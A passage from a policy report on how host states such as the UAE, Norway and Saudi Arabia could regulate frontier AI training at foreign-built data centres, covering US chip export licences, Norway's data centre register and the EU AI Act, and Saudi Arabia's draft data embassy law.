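The two governments also agreed to reserve the campus's computing for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. They promised to improve the "Know-Your-Customer" identity checks that regulate access. The release includes no procedure for approving a provider or for settling a disagreement between the governments about a customer.

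Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* quotes two further Emirati promises announced by the White House. The UAE would build or finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". It would also align its national security regulations more closely with American ones, with strong protections against the diversion of American technology. Diversion here means that chips, or the use of them, reach people the United States wants to exclude, above all in China. Reuters later reported that the UAE had also agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

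The published access terms all concern who uses the chips, so an approved customer such as OpenAI could train a dangerous model in Abu Dhabi without breaking any of them. But the promise to align national security regulations does not obviously prevent the UAE from adopting its own safety rule. If the United States introduced checks on frontier training, the same promise would give the UAE a reason to copy them.

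### The chip licences of November 2025

Sources told Reuters in May 2025 that the UAE might be allowed 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The first published licence for G42 was much smaller. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, estimates that 1 GW of computing needs roughly 500,000 such chips. At that rate, G42's licence would cover about 70 MW, or a third of the first 200 MW at Stargate UAE. The remaining chips would have to be licensed later or brought in by American partners.

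Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was still discussing the details with the companies when it announced the licences, and promised to monitor compliance. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute asked for the requirements to be made public so that chipmakers and data centre operators would know what to expect. It wanted the requirements to cover the physical security of sites, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries, but did not mention tests of AI models.

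An export licence could in principle require the buyer to report large training runs, because the exporting government can attach conditions to how the buyer uses the goods. Washington could therefore regulate training abroad through a licensing system that already exists. The Emirati government could ask for such a condition and help check compliance, but only Washington could add it to the licence.

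### Export group A:5

On 10 July 2026, the United States moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members have access to the widest range of exceptions from American export licensing. Contrary to some press reports, the change did not mean that the UAE could now buy controlled military goods and AI hardware without a licence (National Law Review, *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, 2026).

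Until July, BIS required licences for chip exports to the UAE because the country was in Group D:4, a list that concerns missile technology. Taking the UAE off that list would otherwise have ended the requirement, so the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), applies the requirement to the UAE by name and exempts certain recipients.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips since July 2026 |
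|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless BIS adds the company to the list |

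The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user of the chips are on the list. A listed company would still need a licence to buy chips for an unlisted Emirati firm. The licence requirement also covers transfers within the UAE, so G42 could not pass its chips to another local company without American permission. The United States can punish a breach by refusing more chips, and it has some officials in the UAE by agreement. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country, and American customs officers already inspect passengers and enforce American law at Abu Dhabi's airport.

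The rule loosens American control over individual shipments. G42 no longer has to apply for a licence for each purchase, so the American government can no longer use those applications to attach new conditions. The published rule contains no security or reporting duties for licence-free chips comparable to those announced in November 2025, although BIS may have agreed other terms with G42 privately.

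Washington still controls who can receive chips. An unlisted company can apply for approval, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. They judge each case by American national security and foreign policy interests, taking into account the company's compliance record. The United States can also change the list quickly, because export rules are exempt from the usual public consultation.

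The exemption also has a weaker legal basis for the most powerful chips. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, an analysis for exporters, found that BIS had changed the main licensing provision only for a less powerful class of chips. The list of approved recipients refers to licence-free access for the top class, but the regulation still requires a licence. In the introduction to the rule, BIS promises not to enforce this requirement against those recipients. A later administration could withdraw that promise without changing the requirement.

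The expiry date gives Washington more influence over G42 than over the American companies on the list. G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" within 270 days or apply to keep their status. Most of Stargate UAE's planned growth comes later, so G42 would probably need most of the cluster's chips after its current approval ends. OpenAI and Oracle could import chips under their own exemptions, but American companies would then own more of the hardware.

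The rule does not specify what G42 would have to do to count as an American company. If G42 moved its headquarters or changed its ownership, the United States would gain nationality jurisdiction over the company that builds the site and helps to operate it. The UAE would keep territorial jurisdiction and could still give orders about the buildings. But G42 would no longer be simply an Emirati company regulated by its own government, and it would have to answer to both governments about the same training run.

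### The Microsoft–G42 agreement

Microsoft and G42 had already accepted duties that may go beyond chip security. In April 2024 they announced a $1.5 billion partnership and what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. According to the UAE Embassy, American lawmakers and security officials contributed to the agreement, which contains binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

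Despite the name, it appears to be an agreement between two companies, which consulted both governments while drafting it. If it is an ordinary commercial contract, only Microsoft and G42 could enforce these standards against each other. A government could enforce them only if the contract gave it that right, or if the government made compliance a condition of something it controls, such as an export licence. The embassy gives no details of inspections, penalties or the court that would hear a dispute, so its term "binding" could mean anything from liability for heavy damages to a duty to hold talks.

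Only the standards on responsible AI might concern model safety. Companies use "responsible AI" to cover many things, including fairness, privacy, limits on misuse and testing before release, so the Microsoft–G42 standards might require tests for dangerous abilities or might state only general principles. The standards on the other three subjects protect technology and data from outsiders and would not address a harmful model that an authorised customer trained.

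The agreement is therefore a modest precedent. It suggests that an American company and a local one will accept duties about AI at an overseas site if both governments want them to, and that they can put those duties in a contract instead of a treaty. It is not evidence that either company would let a government stop a training run, and there is no sign that it binds OpenAI at Stargate UAE.

The UAE could also set its own conditions through G42's contracts with tenants. These could require notice before a large training run and proof of a safety evaluation, and allow G42 to suspend the work. Since the national security adviser controls G42, the government might not need a new law. But G42 earns money from its tenants and could waive the conditions without anyone outside the contract knowing. Other governments would have more reason to trust a published law with an independent regulator, particularly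 because the national security adviser has a business interest in the site.

### Tracking the chips

G42 is also testing a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture, which is meant to show American officials in real time where American chips in the UAE are and who is using them. The embassy claims that the system uses cryptography to track every workload on a cluster and every "token", the small unit of text that a language model processes. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has welcomed the system and described it as voluntary.

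If the system works as the embassy claims, it would record far more detail than the billing and power records that data centre operators normally keep. A long job that used most of a cluster would stand out, and officials could ask the tenant whether it was training a model and whether it had given notice. The tenant would also find it harder to disguise one large run as many small ones, because the system would link each workload to a user.

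The system is a pilot, and the descriptions of it come from the Emirati government and a supportive American official, neither of whom has published an independent test. Helberg spoke of clusters that G42 owns and uses, which may not include work that OpenAI runs on machines under its own control. OpenAI would have strong commercial reasons to keep detailed records of its research away from a foreign company. Because the system is meant to exclude forbidden users, it may record little about what permitted users train. To monitor training, the UAE would have to extend the system and give its own regulator access to the results.

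### The strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The strikes followed American and Israeli air attacks on Iran, in a war that had begun in February. Amazon confirmed damage to the buildings and power supply, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage inside, according to Brookings. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

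In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. In October, Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guard, warned that data centres across the region could become targets if the fighting resumed.

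The Emirati authorities reacted by revising the plans. In September, six people familiar with the matter described the changes to Reuters. Four said a network of data centres across the country would probably replace the single 5 GW campus. Officials were considering underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. They also planned drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, stronger concrete, and backup power and cooling. Construction of the Stargate cluster was to continue with some extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to a final decision or what it would cost.

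Spreading the data centres across the country would make it less suitable for the largest training runs, which work best when the chips are close together. Inference would suffer less, because separate sites can answer separate requests. If the plan goes ahead, the Stargate cluster may remain the only Emirati site where a rule on frontier training matters much, unless developers get better at training across several sites.

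A network would also be harder to supervise. Inspectors would have more sites to visit, each with its own grid connection and staff. Other countries could learn little from satellite images about a data centre inside a mountain, so they would have to rely more on the UAE's own reports, or on inspectors the UAE agreed to admit.

The war has also tied the UAE's technology policy more closely to its defence. BIS justified the new export status partly by citing the UAE's "key role advancing U.S. interests" during the American operation against Iran. The UAE depends on the United States for chips and for part of its military protection, and the threat to data centres increases its need for both. In a dispute over safety checks, it could therefore risk losing American chips and protection as well as a tenant.

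The United States could also come to depend on the UAE. Brookings warns that if the United States let costly training clusters concentrate abroad, it might have to make more military commitments to defend them. An American government that relied on machines in Abu Dhabi would have a strong interest in staying on good terms with the UAE. For now the United States relies very little on such machines, because the Stargate cluster is not yet running.

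### What the UAE could demand and what it could lose

As the host state, the UAE could lawfully require every developer to give notice before a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and to show that an independent body had reviewed its safety plan. It could enforce this rule through G42.

Emirati officials already claim broad authority over data centres on security grounds. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's head of cyber security, said in November 2026 that operators must secure them "as sovereign assets from the first design drawing". He wanted protection to cover power lines, subsea cables and every supplier with remote access, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). He was discussing attacks on data centres, not dangerous models. But a foreign developer would control its training run remotely, so a government that checks remote access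 for security reasons would already know who was controlling the computers.

The UAE's best bargaining asset is fast access to electricity. Developers of new AI campuses in the United States can wait years for a grid connection, whereas in the UAE, state-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. These companies are building a 1 GW gas plant for data centres at Al Dhafra, and a solar and battery project that should supply another 1 GW around the clock from 2027. The National calculates that the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE would use almost three times as much electricity at full load as all the country's data centres used in 2025. A developer that gets power a year sooner by building in the UAE might accept a safety review of a few days.

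Brookings warns that host states could use their control over data centres to influence American decisions during a dispute, and that moving elsewhere would be expensive. But it also notes that the United States is among the fastest countries in the world at connecting new data centres to power. The UAE's promise to finance equally large data centres in America weakens its position further, because it helps to create capacity that developers could move their training to.

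If OpenAI left, the Emirati side would bear most of the loss. G42 would still have the buildings and probably the chips, but it could rent the capacity only to customers acceptable to both governments, which would rule out a Chinese tenant. G42 could use the machines for its own models or for Emirati agencies, though these uses might not need 1 GW. The Middle East Institute notes that advanced chips are soon overtaken by the next generation, so the UAE would also need new ones. The United States could not lawfully remove chips already in Abu Dhabi, but it could stop deliveries.

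The UAE has shown little sign of wanting such a dispute. Al Otaiba said in May that the country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. It has also accepted limits in return for American technology before. In its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel on its territory. Washington wanted those limits, so the agreement is a better guide to what the UAE might do with American support than to what it would do alone.

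The shared checks on access are the most practical place to add a safety condition. At present they decide whether a customer may use the campus. The two governments could also require each approved customer to report planned training runs above a threshold and follow a published safety procedure, with loss of access as the penalty. They could start without a new treaty or a separate regulator, and G42's monitoring system could help check the reports. The UAE would need American agreement, because the two governments share control over the customer list and the American companies on it have reserved places.

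Without that agreement, the UAE could start by requiring developers to tell the government how much compute they plan to use and when. Developers would have little to lose from this if officials kept the information secret. The government could apply the rule equally to G42's own models, which would make the rule harder to portray as an attack on American companies. The government would learn whether frontier training was taking place in the country, and could decide later whether to demand safety reviews.

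The UAE could most easily introduce either duty before tenants sign contracts for the remaining 800 MW of the Stargate cluster. But G42 must settle its export status with Washington by 6 April 2027, probably while tenants are still negotiating, and until then the Emirati government has a strong reason to avoid any rule that American officials might dislike.

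## Norway: a data centre register, European AI law and a tenant that left

Any Emirati safety condition would have to fit into a bargain with Washington, whereas Norway regulates data centres through ordinary published law, with a register and a supervisory authority. Norway also belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most of the European Union's market rules to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It therefore has more laws and institutions that could support a rule on training than the UAE does, though none were designed for that purpose.

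### How OpenAI became Microsoft's customer at Narvik

OpenAI announced the Narvik project in July 2025 as its first data centre in Europe. *Introducing Stargate Norway* gave a capacity of 230 MW, with hopes of adding 290 MW, and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale would design and build the site and was expected to own it in equal shares with Aker. OpenAI was less definite about its own role. It did not announce a lease, but welcomed "the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", meaning a customer that commits to buying output in advance.

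The Norwegian state asked for little in return. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Regjeringen Heiagjeng må komme med kraftigere datasenter-politikk*, an editorial in an engineering magazine, complains that the government set no conditions on waste heat, local labour or access for Norwegian researchers. Aker promised not to mine cryptocurrency there, but no law required this. The editorial contrasts this with 1962, when Norway refused the American company Phillips Petroleum exclusive rights to look for oil on Norway's continental shelf.

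Both the ownership and the customer changed in spring 2026. In March, Aker and Nscale moved their joint venture wholly into Nscale, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder, according to ITPro. In April, Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more chips at Narvik, adding to an earlier $6.2 billion commitment there. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had negotiated with Nscale for capacity but reached no agreement. A source told CNBC that OpenAI had wanted about half of the site, according to Quartz.

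OpenAI said that its Norwegian plans were going ahead and that it would use the site through Microsoft. It explained that it had already promised to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and that computing at Narvik could count towards that sum. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* (2026) sets the decision among wider spending cuts at the company.

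OpenAI may therefore still run its models in Norway, but under a contract with Microsoft instead of Nscale. A Norwegian regulator that questioned the operator would be one step further from the developer than under the original plan.

Construction is also later than the first announcement implied. The contractor, Hent, has agreements for three buildings totalling 100 MW and plans to finish them in 2027 (Fenstad, 2026, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*). That makes Epoch AI's projection of 92 MW by the end of 2026 look optimistic.

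The state has gained some influence over the project since the announcement. In May 2026 Nscale (2026) listed Export Finance Norway, a state lender, among the institutions committing $790 million to Narvik. A lender can attach conditions to a loan, although an export-promotion body might have no mandate to ask about AI safety. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* reports that Nscale has also formed a joint venture with the regional energy group Nordkraft to manage the facilities. Norway could order the joint venture to act on the buildings and power, even if Nscale and Microsoft alone controlled the chips.

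### The British pause, and the cost of leaving early

On 9 April 2026, about a week before the Norwegian news, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a smaller project with Nscale and Nvidia for up to 8,000 chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later. OpenAI cited British energy prices and the regulatory environment. When ITPro asked whether similar considerations applied in Norway, OpenAI declined to comment.

Neither case proves that safety rules drive developers away. Norway had no rule on training AI models, and the reported reasons there were a failed negotiation and a cheaper route through Microsoft. The phrase "regulatory environment" could cover planning, electricity, copyright and much else, and neither ITPro nor Quartz connects it to a rule on training.

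The two cases show how little an AI developer has at stake before it signs. OpenAI had publicly attached its name to both projects, but in Norway, at least, it had not signed a lease. Before construction, a host state has strong leverage over the investor but much less over a prospective tenant, which has spent almost nothing. A safety condition is therefore better placed on the operator, which has invested in the site and must pass the condition on to any tenant.

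An operator may find a new tenant when one leaves. Microsoft took the Narvik capacity, and Google was reported to be taking the space that OpenAI had given up in London. But an operator cannot count on this. Røise (2026) reports in *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale* that Microsoft withdrew as the main customer of Nscale's first British data centre after repeated delays. Seglsten (2026) reports in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* that in November Microsoft turned down an option to more than double another contract with Nscale. An operator with one or two large customers will resist any rule that might give them a reason to leave.

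### What Norway's register records

Norway's digitalisation ministry issued *Forskrift om datasenter* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2024), a regulation under the Electronic Communications Act. It requires data centre operators with at least 0.5 MW to register with Nkom, the national communications authority, before they start, and to report changes within two weeks. Nkom can also order smaller operators to register if they are especially important. The regulation took effect on 1 January 2025 and gave existing operators until 1 July to comply.

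The register's 0.5 MW threshold is low enough for a rule on frontier training. With chips as efficient as those planned for Narvik, a 0.5 MW site would hold about 1,400 H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, they would take more than six months to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Nearly every site that could train a frontier model in a useful time should therefore already be in the register.

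The registration form has eleven items. Further duties followed on 1 July 2026, and *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026), a guide by the law firm CMS, describes them. The table compares the combined requirements with what a regulator would want to know about training.

| Information | Norwegian requirement |
|---|---|
| Location and operator | In the register |
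| Owner of the building | In the register since July 2026 |
| Electrical capacity | In the register |
| Number and type of chips | None |
| Customers | Public bodies in the register; the operator keeps records of all customers |
| Customers served by another customer | None apparent |
| Purpose of the computing | A description of the services offered, and the share of power for cryptocurrency mining |
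| Planned training runs | None |

The customer records are the most useful addition. Operators must disclose them on request to Nkom, the police and two security agencies, but only under conditions that mainly concern national security and crime. Because training a large model is not a crime, officials who wanted to know who was training one at Narvik would need a security reason to ask.

Registration is also a much weaker tool than a licence. An operator may open as soon as it has sent in the form. Nkom can order an independent security audit at the operator's expense, and in a crisis it can require the operator to run its services with staff and technology located in Norway. The second power would matter at a site that depended on engineers abroad, but it is meant to keep services going. Nothing in the regulation lets Nkom stop a customer's training run.

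Breaches can cost a company up to 5% of its turnover in the previous financial year. This may be a small penalty for a company that has just finished building and had few sales the year before, which is when a host would most want correct information, though it is a serious one for an established cloud company. The editorial in Teknisk Ukeblad also says that the authorities do not know whether every company that should have registered has done so.

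### Cryptocurrency mining as a test case

On the registration form, operators must estimate how much of their power will go to cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing huge numbers of otherwise useless calculations. By May 2026, nine of the 106 registered data centres had reported mining, with a combined 183 MW. That was about 20% of the registered power of all the data centres in operation, according to Digi.no's *Strøm nok til hele Stavanger går med til å lage kryptovaluta*. Sofie Marhaug, a member of parliament, said it had previously been difficult to find out how much power went to mining.

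The figures are the operators' own estimates, so they do not rule out secret mining. Still, a single extra question gave parliament its first usable answer about what computing is used for. Operators could answer a similar question about large training runs with little effort.

Norway has found it much harder to ban cryptocurrency mining than to ask data centres about it. In 2024 the Norwegian parliament, Stortinget, asked the government to look into a ban. On 12 March 2026 it went further and requested a bill to ban new data centres for mining, according to the law firm Schjødt's *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament*. By August there was still no ban, and the number of mining centres was growing, according to *Krypto-forbud står i stampe* (Kristiansen, 2026).

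At the same March sitting, parliament rejected a proposal to require national licences for all data centres. It would have required data centres to be open about their owners and customers, partly because municipalities often approve a building without knowing who will use it. In July the digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, again refused to introduce licences. She said that power shortages were a matter for energy policy and that licensing might breach EEA law (Digi.no, *Flere partier krever konsesjonskrav for datasentre*, 2026).

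The government reversed its position on 9 November, under a new minister, Torgeir Micaelsen. It now intends to license data centres, and mining will probably not qualify because the government sees no social benefit in it. *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that Statnett, the state grid company, stopped reserving capacity for new data centres the same day and will resume by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Rystad Energy's *Norway Hits the Brakes on Its Data Center Boom* adds that existing mining centres would get no additional grid capacity under the scheme and could face restrictions later. In late November 2026 the scheme was still a plan, and a parliamentary committee was considering three motions to halt or license data centres.

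Norway is thus willing to treat some kinds of computing as less deserving than others, but it has not yet shown that it can enforce the distinction. Mining is an easy case because Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that can do almost nothing else, so an inspector can recognise mining from the equipment. Training and inference run on the same AI chips, so a rule on training could not be enforced that way. Operators can also change what they use a site for, and some Norwegian miners are already converting theirs to AI.

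### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, does not fill the gap, because its duties for developers of the largest models depend on where a company supplies a model. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether or not the provider is in the EU. Article 3 defines placing on the market as first making the model available there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The duties on models therefore cover an American company that trains in Texas and sells access in Germany, but not one that trains in Germany and sells only in America.

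Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. Training is development in the ordinary sense. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

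It is less clear whether the AI Act's duties on models cover internal use. Recital 97 says they should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Recitals help interpret the articles but do not create rules. In line with Recital 97, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for something essential to a service it supplies.

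The text leaves room for dispute over AI research. A company might use an unreleased model to write most of the code for its next model, which it then sells in Europe. One could argue that the unreleased model was essential to the product. The company would reply that it was a development tool, like a compiler, and that customers never received anything from it.

Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The test is whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", so the provider may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Article 55 requires providers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or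 €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101.

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The guidelines tell providers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, so a careful company would often give notice before the run ended. But the Act does not require the company to wait for an answer. The chips that Epoch AI projects for the first part of Narvik, about 265,000 H100-equivalents, could perform 10²⁵ operations in roughly 26 hours. A company that learned on the day training began that the model would meet the threshold could lawfully notify the Commission almost two weeks after the model had passed it.

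### Whether the Act applies in Norway

An EU regulation such as the AI Act has force as Norwegian law only after two steps. The EEA Joint Committee, in which the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein decide by agreement, must add it to the EEA Agreement, and Norway must then make it part of its own law. The Norwegian government put a draft AI law out for consultation in June 2025 and aimed to have it in force by late summer 2026. It is unclear whether the government met that target.

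Bringing the EU's AI Act into Norwegian law would have a limited effect on a developer at Narvik. If the developer sells its model in the EU, it already has duties under the Act. Incorporation would mean that supplying a model in Norway also triggers those duties, but they still wouldn't cover development before a model goes on the market.

The Act also covers AI systems, meaning products built around a model, that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU. If the Act extended to Norway, a regulator might argue that a company running such a system on machines in Narvik was using it there, even if all its staff were in California. The definitions do not specify whether the place of use depends on the location of the machines or of the users. Even if the regulator won, the company's duties would mostly depend on the system's purpose, such as hiring or policing, and would not include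 the safety duties for the largest models.

### A model trained at Narvik and never released

An American developer could obtain capacity at Narvik through Microsoft and train a model with 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 11 days at the projected capacity. It could then copy the finished model to California and use it only to help its own researchers.

Nscale must have registered the site, and its records should list Microsoft as a customer. The Norwegian data centre regulation puts no duty on the developer. The developer probably has no duties under the EU AI Act either, because it has not supplied the model to anyone in the EU and training the model counts as development. No European authority would receive notice of the run, see test results or hear about a serious incident.

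American law may cover part of this. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state. The duty applies wherever the company trains, but it gives Norway no information or control, and it does not require approval before a training run.

The table shows how the position changes with the use of the model.

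| What the developer does with the model | EU duties on models | What a Norwegian rule on training could add |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access in the EU | Yes | Notice before the run starts, enforced through the operator |
| Uses it internally to run a service for European customers | Probably | The same |
| Sells access only outside Europe | No | Notice, a safety plan and site security, where none of these is now required |
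| Uses it only for its own research | Probably not | The same as for sales outside Europe |

A rule tied to the place of training would therefore matter most for models that are never sold in Europe. Norway could require the developer to identify itself, state the planned compute and show how it would protect the model from theft, and could forbid Nscale to supply the machines until the developer had done so. The rule would also make it unnecessary to decide what counts as internal use, because the duty would arise before anyone had decided whether to release the model.

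Once the model was in California, though, Norway could not inspect how the company used it. Norway could make the developer promise to report later test results, but it could enforce that promise only if the developer wanted to train at Narvik again. The rule also would not cover a dangerous model that was trained elsewhere and only run in Norway, unless it applied to inference as well as training.

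There is no public evidence that anyone plans a frontier training run at Narvik. Microsoft describes its expansion as a way to serve cloud customers across Europe, which suggests it will use the site for inference and smaller training jobs. OpenAI has not said what it would run there.

### The licence as a place for a training rule

The planned licence is the obvious place to close the gap. According to Norway's News in English, it will set requirements for operating data centres as well as building them. Qazinform's *Norway moves to license data centers as AI demand strains power grid* reports that existing sites must apply too, so Narvik would need a licence even though it was built earlier. The government could make advance notice of large training runs a licence condition and add a matching question to Nkom's register.

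The government has not proposed this. Its concerns are electricity, land, security and benefit to Norwegian society, and it has not decided how to define that benefit. *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre* (Tveitdal, 2026) reports that the government is looking at Denmark, which has written a definition into law. The legislature would probably have to name AI safety as a purpose too before the licence could carry conditions about it.

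Tung's warning about EEA law would then matter. Companies established in the EEA have the right to set up businesses and sell services throughout it, and an American group can use this right through, for example, an Irish subsidiary. A host may restrict the right for a good public reason if the restriction is proportionate and does not favour local firms. A short notification requirement that applied to every operator above a threshold should be easier to defend than a long approval procedure.

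Once the AI Act was part of Norwegian law, a developer could also argue that it rules out a national condition on training. Recital 1 says the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. Norway could answer that the recital refers to systems, not models, and that the Act cannot have settled the rules for an activity that Article 2(8) excludes from its scope. Norway's answer seems stronger, particularly if the condition is only a duty to give notice, but a court might disagree.

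Demand for electricity gives Norway a strong bargaining position with data centre operators. Data centres have asked for about 34 GW of grid capacity, more than the country's peak demand of about 25 GW, and only 0.8 GW is connected, according to Rystad Energy. A new section of the Energy Act also lets the government move a customer up the queue for reasons of national security. Other customers may then lose capacity they have reserved, but not capacity they have already started using. Operators with unfinished projects therefore have much more to lose from a dispute with the government than those already running. Nscale is one of the operators with unfinished projects. Besides Narvik, it has applied for 1 GW at Helgeland, further south.

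The same shortage may leave Norway with little frontier computing to regulate. *Norway reins in data centre industry amid AI boom* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the licences are to favour defence, police, health and other critical services, while global cloud companies will get less land and power. Micaelsen wants to support Norway's own need for AI, which would not require sites on the scale of Helgeland. If the government refuses projects of that size, a rule on training would apply mainly to Narvik and the few other large sites that already have grid capacity.

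## Saudi Arabia: a draft law that admits foreign law into the data centre

While Norway is preparing to attach more conditions to data centres, Saudi Arabia has proposed to attract them by letting another country's law apply inside. The Saudi communications and technology regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and took comments until 14 May (CST, 2025). The draft would allow data embassies, which are data centres, or parts of them, where the host state lets another state's law apply and limits its own access. According to Tayara's *Saudi Arabia is pioneering the data center embassy model*, the finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, had introduced the idea at Davos earlier that year.

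Despite its name, the draft is mainly about hosting data. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) notes that "AI" appears only in the title. The law firms that summarised the draft mention no training threshold and no safety test for models.

The proposal does not appear to have become law. It was still a draft in January 2026, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026), and in May CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* listed it as not enacted. There seems to be no later report of its adoption or of a revised text.

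Other Saudi rules have meanwhile moved towards more control over what happens in the country. In September 2026 the municipalities ministry approved standard requirements for building and running commercial data centres, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported. Akin's *Saudi Data And AI Authority Proposes Amendments To Implementing Regulations* (2026) describes an October proposal by the data authority to make organisations that handle personal data store it in the country, though they could still transfer it abroad under existing rules.

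### Private, extended and virtual hubs

The draft calls a data embassy a "hub" and sets out three kinds. According to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), a hub can be a whole data centre or a physically separate and clearly marked part of one.

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A foreign government, the "guest country" | An approved operator | An approved service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
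| Whose data it holds | The guest country's own | The operator's or its customers' | The provider's customers' |
| Whose law applies | The guest country's | The guest country's | That of the state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated, for customer content |
| What it needs | A treaty between the two states | A treaty, and an agreement between the operator and the Saudi authorities | Saudi approval of the provider |

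An American AI developer could not use a private hub for a commercial model, because only the guest country may use one. It could probably run an extended hub, since DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) explains that operators may serve themselves as well as others. The United States would first have to sign a treaty with Saudi Arabia and guarantee that the developer followed the applicable law. The developer would not need a treaty if it rented machines in a virtual hub, where the provider would designate American law for its content.

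"Customer content" in a virtual hub includes any software or data that a customer or its end users store, transmit or process there. A developer's code, training data and finished model should all qualify. The draft places this content under the "exclusive jurisdiction" of the designated state's courts and authorities, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. Those courts could order the provider to produce, disclose or preserve content, according to Bird & Bird's *KSA*. Saudi courts could help them (Meenagh, Koroleva and Imam, 2025, *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies*).

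This settles which courts hear disputes about customer content, but it does not clearly cover disputes between the two governments or disputes about the building or the power supply. Pinsent Masons and CMS mention no dispute procedure for private and extended hubs, so the treaty would have to provide one.

### What Saudi authorities would keep

The draft law would let local authorities intervene in a private hub during an emergency, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025). The same provision would apply to extended hubs unless the parties agreed otherwise. The operator of an extended hub would also remain under Saudi law for whatever it did outside the hub. Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope* therefore overstates the draft's protections when it describes the law as forbidding the Saudi state to intrude on foreign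 computer systems.

In a virtual hub, Saudi authorities could act if they reasonably believed that hosting or processing content might be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state". This power could matter for AI safety because it covers harm to other countries. If a foreign government showed that someone was training a model in Riyadh to attack its power grid, Saudi Arabia would have a legal basis for intervening. It would be harder to apply the power to an ordinary frontier training run, since the developer could argue that training a general-purpose model harms nobody. Saudi officials might also never learn about the run, because the draft apparently requires nobody to report it.

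The Council of Ministers could end any hub arrangement to protect Saudi safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest country broke down. But termination would be too slow to stop a training run, because customers in a virtual hub would keep the law's protection for at least 120 days to move their data elsewhere. With chips as efficient as those planned for Narvik, a 50 MW site could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 20 days, so a developer could finish about six runs of that size before the protection expired.

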